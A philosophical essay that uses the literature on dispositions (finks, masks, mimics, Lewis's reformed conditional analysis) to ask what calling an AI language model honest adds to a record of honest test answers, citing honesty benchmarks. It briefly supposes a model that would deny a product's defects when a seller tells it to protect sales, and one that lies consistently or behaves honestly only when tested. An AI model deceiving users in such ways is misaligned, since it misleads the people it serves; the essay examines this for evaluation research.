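# Finks, masks and what it means to call an AI model honest

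## What does calling a model honest add to saying that its answers were honest?

A disposition is a property that concerns how a thing would respond in certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass breaks easily when struck, and it is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. Solubility is another disposition, and so are many character traits. An irritable man is still irritable during a quiet afternoon. Philosophers have argued since the 1930s about what words for dispositions mean.

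Honesty looks like a disposition too, and people now ascribe it to the AI language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is honest asks it questions and checks the answers. The result is a record of honest answers on those occasions. Calling the model honest goes further, because it also covers questions nobody has asked yet, which are mostly the ones users care about. How much further it goes, and whether a record of honest answers can support it, depends on what it takes to have a disposition.

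### True answers, honest answers and honest speakers

A traveller asks a station clerk when the last train leaves. The clerk says 11:10 and believes it, but the timetable changed that morning and the train has already gone, so his answer is honest but false. A second clerk believes the last train leaves at 10:50 and says 11:10 so that the traveller will miss it. Unknown to him, the railway has just moved the train to 11:10, so his answer is dishonest but true. A third clerk has always worked with the station manager standing behind him, and has told every traveller exactly what he believes. If the manager went home, he would send people to the wrong platform for fun. All his answers so far have been honest, but few people would call him honest.

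Researchers who study language models distinguish truth from honesty in much the same way. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call a model accurate when its belief matches the facts. They say it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, with the intent of getting someone to accept the statement as true. How much a model knows therefore doesn't settle whether it is honest. This matters for testing because more capable models get more facts right, so a test that really measures accuracy will make them look more honest when they are only better informed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction and uses "incompetence" for stating a falsehood that the system takes to be true.

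Not everyone separates honesty from accuracy. The survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as "the capacity to state what they believe and what is factually accurate", which would make the first clerk, with his out-of-date timetable, less than honest. The word "capacity" is also odd, because any competent liar has the capacity to state what he believes. Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways under specific conditions, and honesty is surely a propensity.

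An answer is honest if it does not state something the speaker believes is false, whether or not that belief is correct. This assumes that a model has beliefs, which some people dispute. Ren and colleagues avoid this dispute by treating a model's answer as its belief if the model gives it when nothing pressures it to lie and its answers to related questions agree. This works for most purposes, but if a model lied consistently without any pressure, researchers using this method would mistake its lies for beliefs. In some cases they can instead use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it assesses as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight at all into what a model assesses as true.

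### Properties that need never show

Philosophers call what triggers a disposition its stimulus, and the response its manifestation. For fragility, the stimulus is something like a blow and the manifestation something like breaking. Something can have a disposition without ever manifesting it, and Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, treats this as the general criterion for being a disposition. Gilbert Ryle had made the same point in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he wrote that glass "may be brittle without ever being shivered" (quoted in Alston 1971, *Dispositions and Occurrences*).

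Two objects can have different dispositions even if they never behave differently. Suppose an ordinary glass and a toughened one stand on a shelf for fifty years and then go into the same furnace, and nothing ever hits either of them. The ordinary glass was fragile and the toughened one was not. Their difference in fragility lies in what would have happened if something had hit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes this as a mysterious way for objects to differ, and much of the philosophical work on dispositions is an attempt to remove the mystery. Similarly, two language models might both have answered honestly every question anyone had put to them, and yet only one of them might be honest.

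An early attempt to say what the difference consists in came from Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to connect every meaningful word to something observable. His first idea was to define a soluble thing as one that dissolves if someone puts it in water, with "if" in the logician's thinnest sense. In that sense an "if" sentence (a material conditional) counts as true whenever its first half is false. Writing D for the disposition, T for the test and R for the response, the definition is:

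D(x) ↔ (T(x) → R(x))

In *Dispositions and modals*, Anthony points out that his computer has never been in a solvent, so it is soluble by this definition. By the same reasoning, a model that nobody had ever asked anything would be perfectly honest. Carnap saw the problem and fell back on a rule that defines the word only for things that someone has tested, which leaves open whether an untested thing is soluble. That is less absurd but not much more useful, since a developer would like to know whether a model is honest before releasing it, just as a buyer wants to know that a glass is fragile before dropping it.

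### What would happen if

Nearly everyone repaired this by changing the "if" to a counterfactual one. A counterfactual conditional, such as "If someone had struck this match, it would have lit", is about what would happen in a hypothetical situation, usually one that has not come about. It can be true of a dry match and false of a damp one even if neither is ever struck.

To judge such a sentence, we imagine the match being struck and keep most other facts fixed, including the oxygen in the room. We cannot keep them all fixed, because one of them is that the match never lit. Deciding which facts to keep is an old and difficult problem. The most popular answer among philosophers, due mainly to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, is to take the possible situations in which the "if" part holds, pick out the nearest ones, meaning those that differ least from the actual situation, and check whether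 the "then" part holds in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses the example of a glass that someone might have dropped. Nobody who wonders what would have happened to it considers a situation in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around the glass or a wizard makes it indestructible, because such situations are further from the actual one than they need to be.

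Adding a detail to the "if" part of a claim can change what would have happened. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Both claims are true, because the second concerns a situation more remote from the actual one. Similarly, perhaps a model would tell a customer about a product's defects if the customer asked, but would deny them if the customer asked after the seller had told it to protect sales. Anyone who says "it would answer honestly if someone asked" therefore has to say a little about the circumstances in which someone asks.

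### Spelling out the word first

Most words for dispositions don't state the stimulus or the manifestation. "Fragile" states neither, and both are hard to specify. Shattering is surely one manifestation of fragility, but a fragile house of cards collapses without shattering. Striking is surely one stimulus, but twisting and shaking might count too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions calls a disposition conventional if its name is a single ordinary word. It contrasts these with canonical dispositions, such as the disposition to break in response to a blow, whose names state both the stimulus and the manifestation.

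Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, proposed to handle the two kinds of name in two steps. The first is to restate the ordinary word as a disposition with an explicit stimulus and response, and the second is to analyse what it is to have a disposition of that kind. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, illustrates this with a live wire. The first step turns "The wire is live" into "the wire is disposed at noon to conduct current when touched by a conductor", and the second step analyses only this restated sentence.

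The division matters because a problem at the first step is no evidence about the second. Lewis's example is poison. Someone might define a poison as a substance disposed to cause death if a person swallows it, and then notice that people who also take the antidote survive. On Lewis's view, the definition needs "without its antidote" added to the stimulus, and this correction concerns the word "poison", not dispositions in general. Words also differ in which routes from stimulus to response they allow. HIV counts as a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. Lewis thought "fragile" was more restrictive, with some requirement that the breaking happen in the direct and standard way.

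The first step, specifying the stimulus, takes a good deal of care for "honest", because not just any question will do. A habitual liar asked for the capital of France will probably say Paris, since he gains nothing by lying. The question has to be one that the speaker has some reason to answer falsely. For a model, that reason might be an instruction to mislead, or a goal that the truth would get in the way of. It also matters who is asking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the case of someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers, and we are unlikely to call her honest.

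Applied to people, "honest" covers much more than answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person also prefers honest friends, dislikes seeing deception succeed, and avoids lying because it would be lying. Someone who deals honestly only from fear of being found out does not qualify, so whether a person is honest seems to depend on what produces the behaviour, as it does with whether a thing is fragile. Philosophers call a disposition with many kinds of manifestation multi-track. Having many tracks need not defeat an analysis in terms of conditionals, since, as Alston notes, the list of conditionals can be long or even endless. Researchers who test models mostly look at one track, what the model states in answer to questions. Someone may reasonably object that this is too thin to count as honesty, but that objection is to the researchers'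 definition, and it leaves open what it takes for a model to have even the thin disposition.

### The simple conditional analysis

For the second step there was, for much of the twentieth century, a standard answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits explicit versions of it to Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine. A thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus, at a given time, if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus at that time. This is the simple conditional analysis. In symbols, with A > C for "if A were the case, C would be the case", it reads:

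D(x) ↔ (T(x) > R(x))

This analysis differs from Carnap's first attempt only in the kind of conditional it uses. The untested computer no longer counts as soluble, because it does not dissolve in the nearest situation in which someone drops it in water. Lewis stated the analysis with two examples, a glass that would break if struck and an irascible man who would become angry if provoked, so philosophers plainly meant it to cover people's character as well as the physical properties of objects.

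Put the thin disposition through it and the result is an account of honesty in models:

*A model is honest if and only if, were someone to ask it a question that it has some reason to answer falsely, it would not state what it believes false.*

A model manifests honesty partly by refraining from lying, whereas a glass manifests fragility by breaking, which is a visible event. A model that refrains from lying may give a true answer, decline to answer or admit that it does not know, and all of these satisfy the condition. That fits ordinary honesty fairly well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics, an honest person treats "That would be a lie" as a strong reason against making a statement, but "That would be the truth" as only a weaker sort of reason to speak, since she may also be discreet. Ren and colleagues likewise record a model's evasions separately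 from its lies. But a program that replied "no comment" to everything would also never state what it believes false, and it would be strange to admire its honesty. The condition is therefore interesting only for a model that answers questions and has beliefs it could contradict.

If the analysis were correct, testing a model for honesty would be as straightforward as testing a glass for fragility, and it wouldn't destroy the thing tested. No situation is nearer to the actual one than itself, so when a tester actually asks a question that the model has reason to answer falsely, she doesn't need to consider a hypothetical one. The conditional for that question, at that moment, is true if and only if the model doesn't state what it believes false. According to the analysis, the model has the disposition exactly when the conditional is true, so she has also found out whether the model had the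 disposition.

She would still have the ordinary worries of anyone who runs a test. She might have mistaken what the model believes, or the question might have given it no real reason to lie. She must also generalise from a sample of perhaps a thousand questions to the countless others that users will ask. More care and more questions would reduce all these worries. The analysis does rule out the worry that the model might have passed a well-run test, on a fair sample of questions, without having been honest in even this thin sense when the test began.

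The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue on the strength of one action, or even a series of similar ones, especially without knowing the person's reasons. One reason for caution is that human honesty shows itself in many ways, which a few answers cannot cover. Lewis gave another reason, which applies even to glasses. He thought the counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis refuted it, but he kept it as "a rough and ready generalization" because fragile things mostly break when struck. Anyone who infers from a model's test answers that it is honest relies on a similar generalization, and needs some reason to expect it to hold as well for language models as it does for glassware.

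## How can a thing have a disposition it would not show, or show one it does not have?

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing has a disposition if and only if it would give the response on meeting the stimulus. A single thing that has a disposition but would not show it, or that would give the response without having the disposition, is enough to refute the analysis. The literature contains many examples of both.

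Most of the cases depend on the property that underlies a disposition. When a fragile glass is struck and breaks, the blow and some property of the glass, presumably to do with how its molecules hold together, jointly cause it to break. In *Finkish Dispositions* Lewis calls such a property the causal basis of the glass's fragility. Different fragile things can have different causal bases, and a house of cards surely has a different one from a wine glass.

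### The dead wire and the live one

In his 1994 paper *Dispositions and Conditionals*, C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire, one that is not disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. Attached to the wire is a machine he called an electro-fink. As Hájek relates the case, the machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts.

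The wire is dead while nobody is touching it, because the machine is idle. If someone touched it with a conductor, it would conduct, because the machine would make it live. The conditional is therefore true of the wire even though the wire lacks the disposition, which refutes the claim that anything that would give the response has the disposition. Lewis calls this a finkish lack, in which a thing lacks a disposition but the stimulus itself would cause it to gain that disposition in time to manifest it.

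The current in this case is real, and the wire really has the disposition while the current flows. An electrician who touches the wire and gets a shock is right to think that it is live. She would be wrong to conclude that it was live before she touched it, because her touch made it live.

Martin also describes a reverse cycle, in which the machine is attached to a live wire and makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live as long as no conductor touches it, but it would not conduct if one did. This refutes the other half of the analysis, the claim that anything with the disposition would give the response. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if the stimulus would remove it before the thing could manifest it.

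In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer takes a liking to a fragile glass that is just like every other glass from the same production line. He leaves it unchanged and watches it, resolved that if anything ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough, before it has time to break. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if something struck it.

The dispositions in these stories are ordinary ones, and dispositions come and go for everyday reasons. Lewis mentions that glass-blowers heat-treat a new joint to make it less fragile, and that peace and quiet can soothe an irascible man. If so many things can remove a disposition, the disposition's own stimulus might be one of them.

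The names for these cases vary from author to author. Martin named the machine's settings. Its ordinary cycle produces what Lewis calls a finkish lack, and its reverse cycle produces what Lewis calls a finkish disposition. Hájek notes that David Manley and Ryan Wasserman call the second kind of case, where the thing loses its disposition, a "reverse fink". Schrenk's *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (2010) uses "electro-fink", without "reverse", for the machine that stops the current, which is Martin's reverse cycle. Lewis's terms are less confusing because they describe the wire before anyone tests it.

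Something close to a finkish disposition occurs in the human eye. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, imagines a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but can tell when somebody is about to look at it, and blushes bright red. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the rods of the retina, behaves rather like this, he says. It is crimson in near darkness, but light bleaches it, first to yellow and then to transparency, so good viewing conditions destroy the colour that an observer wants to see. No observer can see the chameleon's green, but people can see rhodopsin's crimson in light too weak to bleach it, which is the only reason they know about it.

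### The packed glass and the poison

Johnston's example of a mask is a fragile glass cup with packing inside it. When a glass cup breaks, a few molecular bonds give way, then the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way together and it shatters. The packing supports the cup from within and stops it from deforming. The cup would not break if someone hit it, but it is still fragile, which is why somebody packed it. It has the disposition but would not give the response, so it refutes the same half of the analysis as the sorcerer's glass.

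A mask prevents a disposition from manifesting while the disposition and its causal basis remain. Alexander Bird described such cases in 1998 and called the interfering factor an antidote. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* quotes his definition of an antidote as something with "the effect of breaking the causal chain leading to" the response. One of the paper's examples is a device that absorbs the shock waves when something strikes a glass.

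The name "antidote" comes from the most familiar case, in which someone swallows a poison and its antidote together and survives. The poison is as toxic in his stomach as it was in the bottle, but the antidote stops it from killing him. This is masking only if the antidote protects the body and leaves the poison unchanged. An antidote that broke the poison down into something harmless before it could do any damage would be a fink.

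Lewis, who preferred to include the antidote in the definition of "poison", suspected that the two sides were only describing the same facts differently. He argued that anyone who speaks of masking will still want to say the poison has a further disposition to kill people who take it without the antidote. That seems right, but it is no objection to masking. A packer can say both that a cup is fragile and that it would break if someone hit it without the packing, and there seems to be no reason she should have to choose.

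Masks are also common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people routinely protect fragile and valuable objects with packaging, so these counterexamples don't depend on magic or imaginary machines. A mask can be in place long before any test. *On Dispositional Masks* gives the example of a glass in bubble wrap that nobody ever drops. The wrapping still masks the glass's fragility, although nothing that actually happens to the glass reveals this.

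### The Hater of Styrofoam

Lewis credits the remaining case, more or less, to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man called the Hater of Styrofoam cannot bear the sound, and whenever he hears it he comes and tears the dish apart. While he is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if anyone struck it. Most people would still deny that the dish is fragile, so the conditional is again true while the disposition is absent.

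The Hater is a mimic, something that brings about the response in a thing that lacks the disposition. Johnston has a similar case in which an angel, offended by a gaudy gold chalice, has decided to shatter it when someone drops it. The chalice is as sturdy as any other lump of gold. Johnston says the cause of the breaking lies outside the chalice, so the breaking is evidence about the angel.

A mimic and a finkish lack refute the same half of the analysis in different ways. In the finkish lack, the electro-fink makes the dead wire live for a while. In the mimic, the dish is no less tough when the Hater picks it up, and it breaks because he is strong enough to break tough things.

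Lewis attributed the styrofoam case to the restrictive meaning of "fragile", and admitted he had no idea whether calling the dish fragile would be false or merely misleading. He may be right about the word, but the case is still a problem for anyone who infers a disposition from a response, because they also need to know how the response came about.

Even when a thing has a disposition, it can behave as the disposition would lead us to expect without manifesting it. In what Johnston calls veridical mimicking, a deranged guardian angel breaks a glass that really is fragile, by means unrelated to its fragility. Lewis describes a related case in which a blow would instantly remove the causal basis of a glass's fragility and supply another. The glass is fragile before and during the blow, and it breaks. But the breaking does not manifest the fragility it had before the blow, because by then it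 is fragile for a different reason. In both cases the simple conditional analysis correctly classifies the glass as fragile, but only by luck.

### What happens to the basis

A fink changes a disposition's causal basis, either removing it from a thing that had it or giving it to a thing that lacked it. A mask leaves the basis in place but blocks the process that leads from the stimulus to the response. The results can look the same, as when the sorcerer's glass and the packed cup both survive the hammer.

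Removing the interfering factor and testing again doesn't distinguish a fink from a mask. The cup breaks if someone unpacks it and hits it, and the sorcerer's glass breaks if someone hits it while he is asleep, so the second test shows only that both were fragile. To find out whether a fink or a mask kept the object from breaking, an investigator would have to examine it during the original test. The packed cup would still have its weak structure when the hammer hit, whereas the sorcerer's glass would have changed.

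Whether something is a fink or a mask can also depend on the bearer, the object said to have the disposition. A nuclear reactor contains a pile of uranium that is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and a fail-safe mechanism that lowers boron rods into the pile to prevent one. The rods don't change the uranium itself, so with respect to the uranium they look like a mask. Busck Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, is inclined to think that they do change the larger system of uranium and rods, because they alter how its parts are arranged. If so, the mechanism is a fink with respect to the reactor and a mask with respect to its fuel. Both descriptions can be true of the same physics because they concern different bearers.

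A disposition can also fail to show when the response involves two things. Lewis imagines that he and a coloured disc are disposed so that, if they came together, the disc would give him a sensation of yellow. But coming near the disc would change him so that he no longer saw yellow, and would leave the disc as it was. His disposition to see yellow is therefore finkish. The disc's disposition to produce the sensation is not finkish, but it never shows, because it is a disposition to affect Lewis as he would have been without the change. Lewis applies this to Saul Kripke's example of "killer yellow", a shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it. Nobody could ever have a sensation of the shade, but Lewis argues that this alone does not refute the theory that colours are dispositions to produce sensations.

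### How the cases became known

The mistake in these cases also occurs in analyses of things other than dispositions. Suppose someone proposes that a man is asleep if and only if he would not answer a friend who shouted in his ear. The shout would wake a sleeping man, and he would answer. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, found mistakes of this general kind in the work of well-known epistemologists and in ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good". Roughly, the fallacy is to analyse a claim with a conditional and forget that making the "if" part true might change whether the original claim is true.

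Martin had his counterexamples long before he published them in 1994. Lewis calls the refutation "a matter of folklore" and says he heard it from Ian Hunt. Johnston's 1992 paper set out mimicking, masking and what he called altering (roughly Lewis's finkish disposition). He adds in a note that Martin had reportedly discussed mimicked and masked dispositions in his Sydney classes thirty years earlier. Lewis replied to Martin in 1997 with a repaired analysis based on what would happen if the thing kept the disposition's causal basis throughout the test. In 1998 Bird used antidotes to argue that the repair fails.

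### Does the disposition vanish quickly enough?

Some philosophers have tried to save the simple analysis by denying that the counterexamples are genuine. One argument depends on how quickly the live wire on the reverse cycle goes dead when a conductor touches it. If it takes a moment, the wire is still live during that moment, so it conducts and the conditional is true after all. If there is no delay, the case involves instantaneous causation, which is contrary to how the world normally works. Lewis accepted such cases, but he granted that an objector could fairly refuse to trust our intuitions about anything so fantastic.

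An obvious way out is to let the machine detect an approaching conductor and make the wire dead before contact, much as Johnston's chameleon blushes before anyone looks. Lewis thought the objector could answer this as well. To judge what would happen if a conductor touched the wire at noon, we can suppose the contact and keep everything before noon as it actually was. No conductor was actually approaching, so the machine had done nothing, and the wire would have conducted. Someone who insists that the machine would already have acted is reasoning backwards, from the contact to whatever must have led up to it. Philosophers call this backtracking, and many think it out of place in conditionals like these. The objector can stipulate that the analysis does not allow it.

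Lewis's solution was to allow the delay and choose a response that takes time. Many dispositions work through a process that has to build up before anything visible happens. His examples are the accumulation of charge, neurotransmitter, tiny cracks and vexation. If the disposition disappears halfway through, the process stops and the response never comes, so the machine doesn't have to act instantly. On its reverse cycle it can be an ordinary circuit-breaker, provided that the response in question is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone. When a person touches the wire, a little current flows, the breaker trips, and the person lives.

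Lewis concedes that the wire's disposition to begin the process is not finkish. The wire does start to conduct, and a sensitive enough meter would detect the small current. An observer who knew what this first stage looked like might therefore catch the disposition before it vanished, while one who waited for the complete response would see nothing.

Finkish lacks raise the same question in reverse, since the new causal basis has to arrive in time to help cause the breaking. Lewis answers that it can arrive while the stimulus is still present. Even if the blow is over, the new basis might combine with its after-effects to break the glass.

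### Is it really two dispositions?

Another argument is that philosophers have considered only part of the object. A glass might have two internal features, one that would by itself make the glass break when struck, and another that would remove the first as soon as a blow landed. The objector says that the glass as a whole has a compound disposition and so doesn't break when struck. We call it fragile only because we consider one feature and ignore the other.

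Lewis disagreed, but he saw no need to argue about this kind of glass, because the sorcerer's glass has no such second feature. The next glass off the production line, which nobody guards, is an exact duplicate of the sorcerer's glass. It is certainly disposed to break when struck, and certainly not disposed to turn tough. If exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, then the same is true of the sorcerer's glass, and the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer.

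This reply depends on the principle that dispositions are intrinsic. A thing has an intrinsic property whatever its surroundings, and so shares it with every exact duplicate. Lewis defends the principle with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who picks a fight with Willie will regret it, but it would be odd to say that Willie is disposed to hurt people, since his brother does the hurting. Lewis thought that the simple analysis and the principle, which conflict here, both had some appeal, but that the analysis clearly had less. The case of the packed cup needs much the same support. *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (Choi 2003) argues that a defender of the conditional analysis can escape Bird's cases as they stand, but that the cases succeed if we assume that dispositions are intrinsic.

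Hájek does not accept the principle. He argues that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, while an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He says the sorcerer's glass is likewise not disposed to break when struck, partly because of the sorcerer's presence. A follower of Lewis could answer that the match in the vacuum is still disposed to light when struck in oxygen, but has no oxygen around it.

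But Hájek's disagreement with Lewis is narrower than it sounds. He accepts that the sorcerer's glass is fragile and that the wire on the reverse cycle is live, but denies that "fragile" means the same as the philosophers' phrase "disposed to break when struck". So he too thinks that a thing can be fragile without its being true that it would break if struck, and "honest" is an ordinary word like "fragile". Avoiding this result requires a position as hard to accept as that of Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, the simple analysis's most determined defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their position implies that Martin's first wire is live merely because it has an electro-fink attached, although an exact duplicate beside it without one is dead.

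The table shows the four cases. "During the test" means the whole time the response would take, because a finkish disposition may still be present at the first instant of contact. An ordinary fragile glass would get a yes in every column, and an ordinary steel mug would get a no in every column. A tester who watches only for the response sees only the last column.

| Case | Disposition present before the test? | Disposition present during the test? | Does the response occur? |
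|---|---|---|---|
| Finkish disposition (live wire on the reverse cycle, sorcerer's glass) | Yes | No | No |
| Finkish lack (dead wire on the electro-fink) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mask (packed glass, poison with its antidote) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mimic (styrofoam dish near the Hater) | No | No | Yes |

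## Can the conditional analysis be repaired?

Martin concluded from his electro-fink that nobody could explain dispositions in terms of anything more basic, because every property has inseparable qualitative and dispositional sides. Lewis thought this was an overreaction. In *Finkish Dispositions* he kept the idea that a disposition is a matter of what would happen in certain conditions, and looked for a more complicated conditional that would get Martin's cases right. Other philosophers have tried to improve Lewis's conditional, gone back to the simple one, or given up on conditionals. The choice affects what someone testing a glass or a language model would have to find out before calling it fragile or honest.

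### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis assumes that every disposition has a causal basis, and proposes that a thing has a disposition exactly when it has a causal basis for that disposition. The hard part is saying when a property B is such a basis. He adds requirements one by one, each to handle a particular kind of case.

B must be a property that the thing has before the stimulus arrives. This excludes the dead wire on the electro-fink, which gains the property that lets it conduct only when something touches it. B must also be intrinsic. Otherwise, having a very big brother could be the basis of a disposition in Willie to hurt people. This restriction carries a risk. If physicists had discovered that an electron's negative charge depended on the state of an aether around it, the analysis would imply that electrons are not disposed to repel one another. Lewis preferred that risk to wrongly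 attributing the disposition to Willie.

The sorcerer's glass has a suitable B, presumably its molecular structure, but would lose it if anything struck it. So Lewis asks what would happen if something struck the glass and it kept B for as long as breaking takes. A counterfactual can suppose this even though the glass would not keep B if struck. As with the match in the room without oxygen, adding a detail to the supposition can change what would happen, so it can be true both that the glass would lose B if struck and that it would break if it were struck and kept B.

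This is still too generous. Suppose the sorcerer would turn a tough blue cup fragile the moment anything struck it. If the cup were struck and stayed blue, it would break, so its colour would qualify as the basis of a fragility it does not have. Lewis also considers the contrived property of being either unstruck or breaking. Anything that is struck and keeps this property must break, as a matter of logic. To exclude both cases, he requires that the stimulus and the thing's having B would together *cause* the response.

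A glass with only half of what it needs would still get through. Imagine that B and another property, B′, would together make a glass break when struck, and that this glass has B but would gain B′ only when something struck it. B would then be among the causes of the breaking, since part of a cause is still a cause, and the glass would count as fragile while it lacked B′. Lewis therefore requires the stimulus and B to be a complete cause as far as the thing's own properties are concerned. He calls this an x-complete cause, where x is the thing. Events outside the thing may contribute as well. The finished analysis reads:

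*A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t an intrinsic property B for which the following holds. There is a later time t′ such that, if s happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.*

Lewis called this "an unlovely mouthful". A shorter version might be that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck with its intrinsic character unchanged. He rejected that because a glass whose intrinsic character did not change at all would not bend or vibrate, and so would not break, which would wrongly imply that it is not fragile.

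Lewis's analysis has the surprising consequence that a thing can have two opposite dispositions at once. The glass with two internal features, one of which would remove the other if the glass were struck, is disposed both to break and not to break, although only its disposition to survive would ever show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi disagrees, holding that an object is not fragile if one of its own properties would remove the fragile structure when something struck it.

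If Lewis is right, a tester needs evidence about what is inside an object as well as what it does. If a cup breaks, she has to show that whatever made it break was there before the blow, and if a glass survives, she has to rule out that it had a suitable basis and lost it. She may be able to do this without examining the object's internal structure directly. If she hits an exact duplicate of the sorcerer's glass where he isn't watching and it breaks, the glass he guards has the same basis and is fragile too.

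### Masks again

The reformed analysis deals with finks, but Bird and others have argued that it fails for masks and mimics. The packed cup keeps its molecular structure, B, throughout the blow and still does not break. Requiring it to keep B therefore makes no difference, and the analysis wrongly implies that the cup is not disposed to break when struck. The analysis makes the opposite mistake about the styrofoam dish. When struck, the dish would keep the structure that produces its distinctive sound. That structure and the blow would together cause the Hater to destroy the dish, so the dish counts as disposed to break.

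Lewis answered by specifying the stimulus and the response more exactly. The relevant stimulus for the cup is being struck without packing around it, and the relevant response for the dish is breaking by the direct and standard process. But this fits badly with his principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the cup is disposed to break when struck. If the packed cup has only the disposition to break when struck without packing, the two cups have different dispositions even though they differ only in their surroundings. Lewis had used the same principle to argue, against the simple analysis, that the sorcerer's glass is fragile.

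There is also no end to the things that can mask a disposition. *On Dispositional Masks* takes this point from Mumford, and adds that even a fully specified stimulus might not determine what happens. If some laws of nature are probabilistic, two identical glasses could fall in identical circumstances and only one break.

Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, tries to handle masks without listing them. He asks what would happen if the stimulus, the basis and the response depended on one another only in the ordinary way, with the stimulus and the basis interacting directly to produce the response. Suppose a sorcerer would throw a protective coating over a glass whenever it was struck. The response would then also depend on the stimulus through the sorcerer. Without that extra dependence the glass would break, whereas the dish would not break without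 the corresponding dependence on the Hater.

This works well when the interference is a reaction to the blow, but it is less clear what to say about packing that was there all along. Schlosser allows the response to depend on background conditions, and someone might reasonably count the absence of packing as one of them. If so, the packed cup already meets his condition but still wouldn't break.

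### Keeping the simple analysis

Choi and Gundersen think that philosophers gave up the simple analysis too easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the packed cup is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing, which is a different disposition. The simple analysis gives the right result for both, because the cup would not break if someone hit it as it is, but would break if someone hit it without the packing. They treat the sorcerer's glass the same way. Choi accepts that the styrofoam dish near the Hater is disposed to break when struck, but adds that it is not disposed to break when struck in the Hater's absence.

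This is attractive because it treats finks, masks and mimics in the same way, whereas Lewis needs a separate device for almost every kind of case. It is also less shocking than it sounds. Choi can agree that the packed cup is *fragile*, because he thinks the ordinary word already means "disposed to break when struck in the absence of finks, masks and mimics".

The drawback is that a thing can gain or lose the unqualified disposition when only its surroundings change. *Teleological Dispositions* adds that if the famous cases are not counterexamples, it is hard to see why so many people have had the intuition that they are.

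Evidence about the unqualified disposition is easy to get. Someone who hits the packed cup and sees it survive has learned that, in its packing, it is not disposed to break when struck. But buyers want to know whether the cup is fragile. To find out, the tester needs to hit it with no interfering factor present and to know that none is present, which she cannot learn from the result of the blow. Choi and Gundersen have moved the difficulty from the analysis of dispositions to the meaning of "fragile", and the same would be true of "honest".

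### "Under normal conditions"

Excluding masks also makes the analysis circular, because a mask is defined in terms of dispositions. Many philosophers have preferred a vaguer clause, such as "under normal conditions" or "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). They say a fragile glass is one that would break if struck under normal conditions.

Martin asked what has to stay equal. If the answer is the glass's dispositions, the analysis is circular. If nobody can give an answer, the clause may be empty, because it would amount to saying that the glass would break if struck unless it didn't, which is also true of a steel mug. Lewis avoids the circularity by specifying that B has to stay the same and identifying B by what it would cause.

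Taking "normal" to mean "usual" does not repair the analysis, because masks are common. Michael Fara points out that he is disposed to fall asleep when tired and that street noise sometimes prevents it. Schlosser is not sure this is a mask, since the brain's processing of the noise might interfere with the basis of the disposition, but packaging and car brakes are other examples of common masks. *Teleological Dispositions* develops another of Fara's arguments with the example of someone who takes a poison and its antidote. We would naturally tell him that the poison would normally have killed him and, if he asked why, that it is disposed to kill people who swallow it. Normal conditions are then the ones in which the poison does what it is disposed to do, which makes the analysis uninformative.

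Appealing to "ideal conditions" has the opposite problem. A sheet of paper would break when dropped if conditions were ideal for its breaking, but nobody thinks paper is fragile. *On Dispositional Masks* attributes this objection to David Manley and Ryan Wasserman.

It is still useful to state conditions. A manufacturer who says that a glass breaks when someone drops it from a metre onto bare concrete at room temperature has made a substantial claim that anyone can check. But the claim isn't an analysis of fragility, because it leaves out other ways of breaking a glass, and a mask that nobody thought to exclude could still make it false. Test results are good evidence only if the tester fixes the conditions before she sees them. Otherwise she could call the conditions abnormal whenever the glass survived, and no result could count against the claim.

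### The block with one weak spot

Manley and Wasserman argued in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) that conditional analyses have trouble even when nothing interferes. One problem involves what they call Achilles' heels. In the version from *Teleological Dispositions*, a concrete block withstands any sledgehammer blow except one that lands on a particular spot with exactly the right force. Hitting it that way is nearly impossible, so although the block could shatter when struck, nobody would say it is disposed to.

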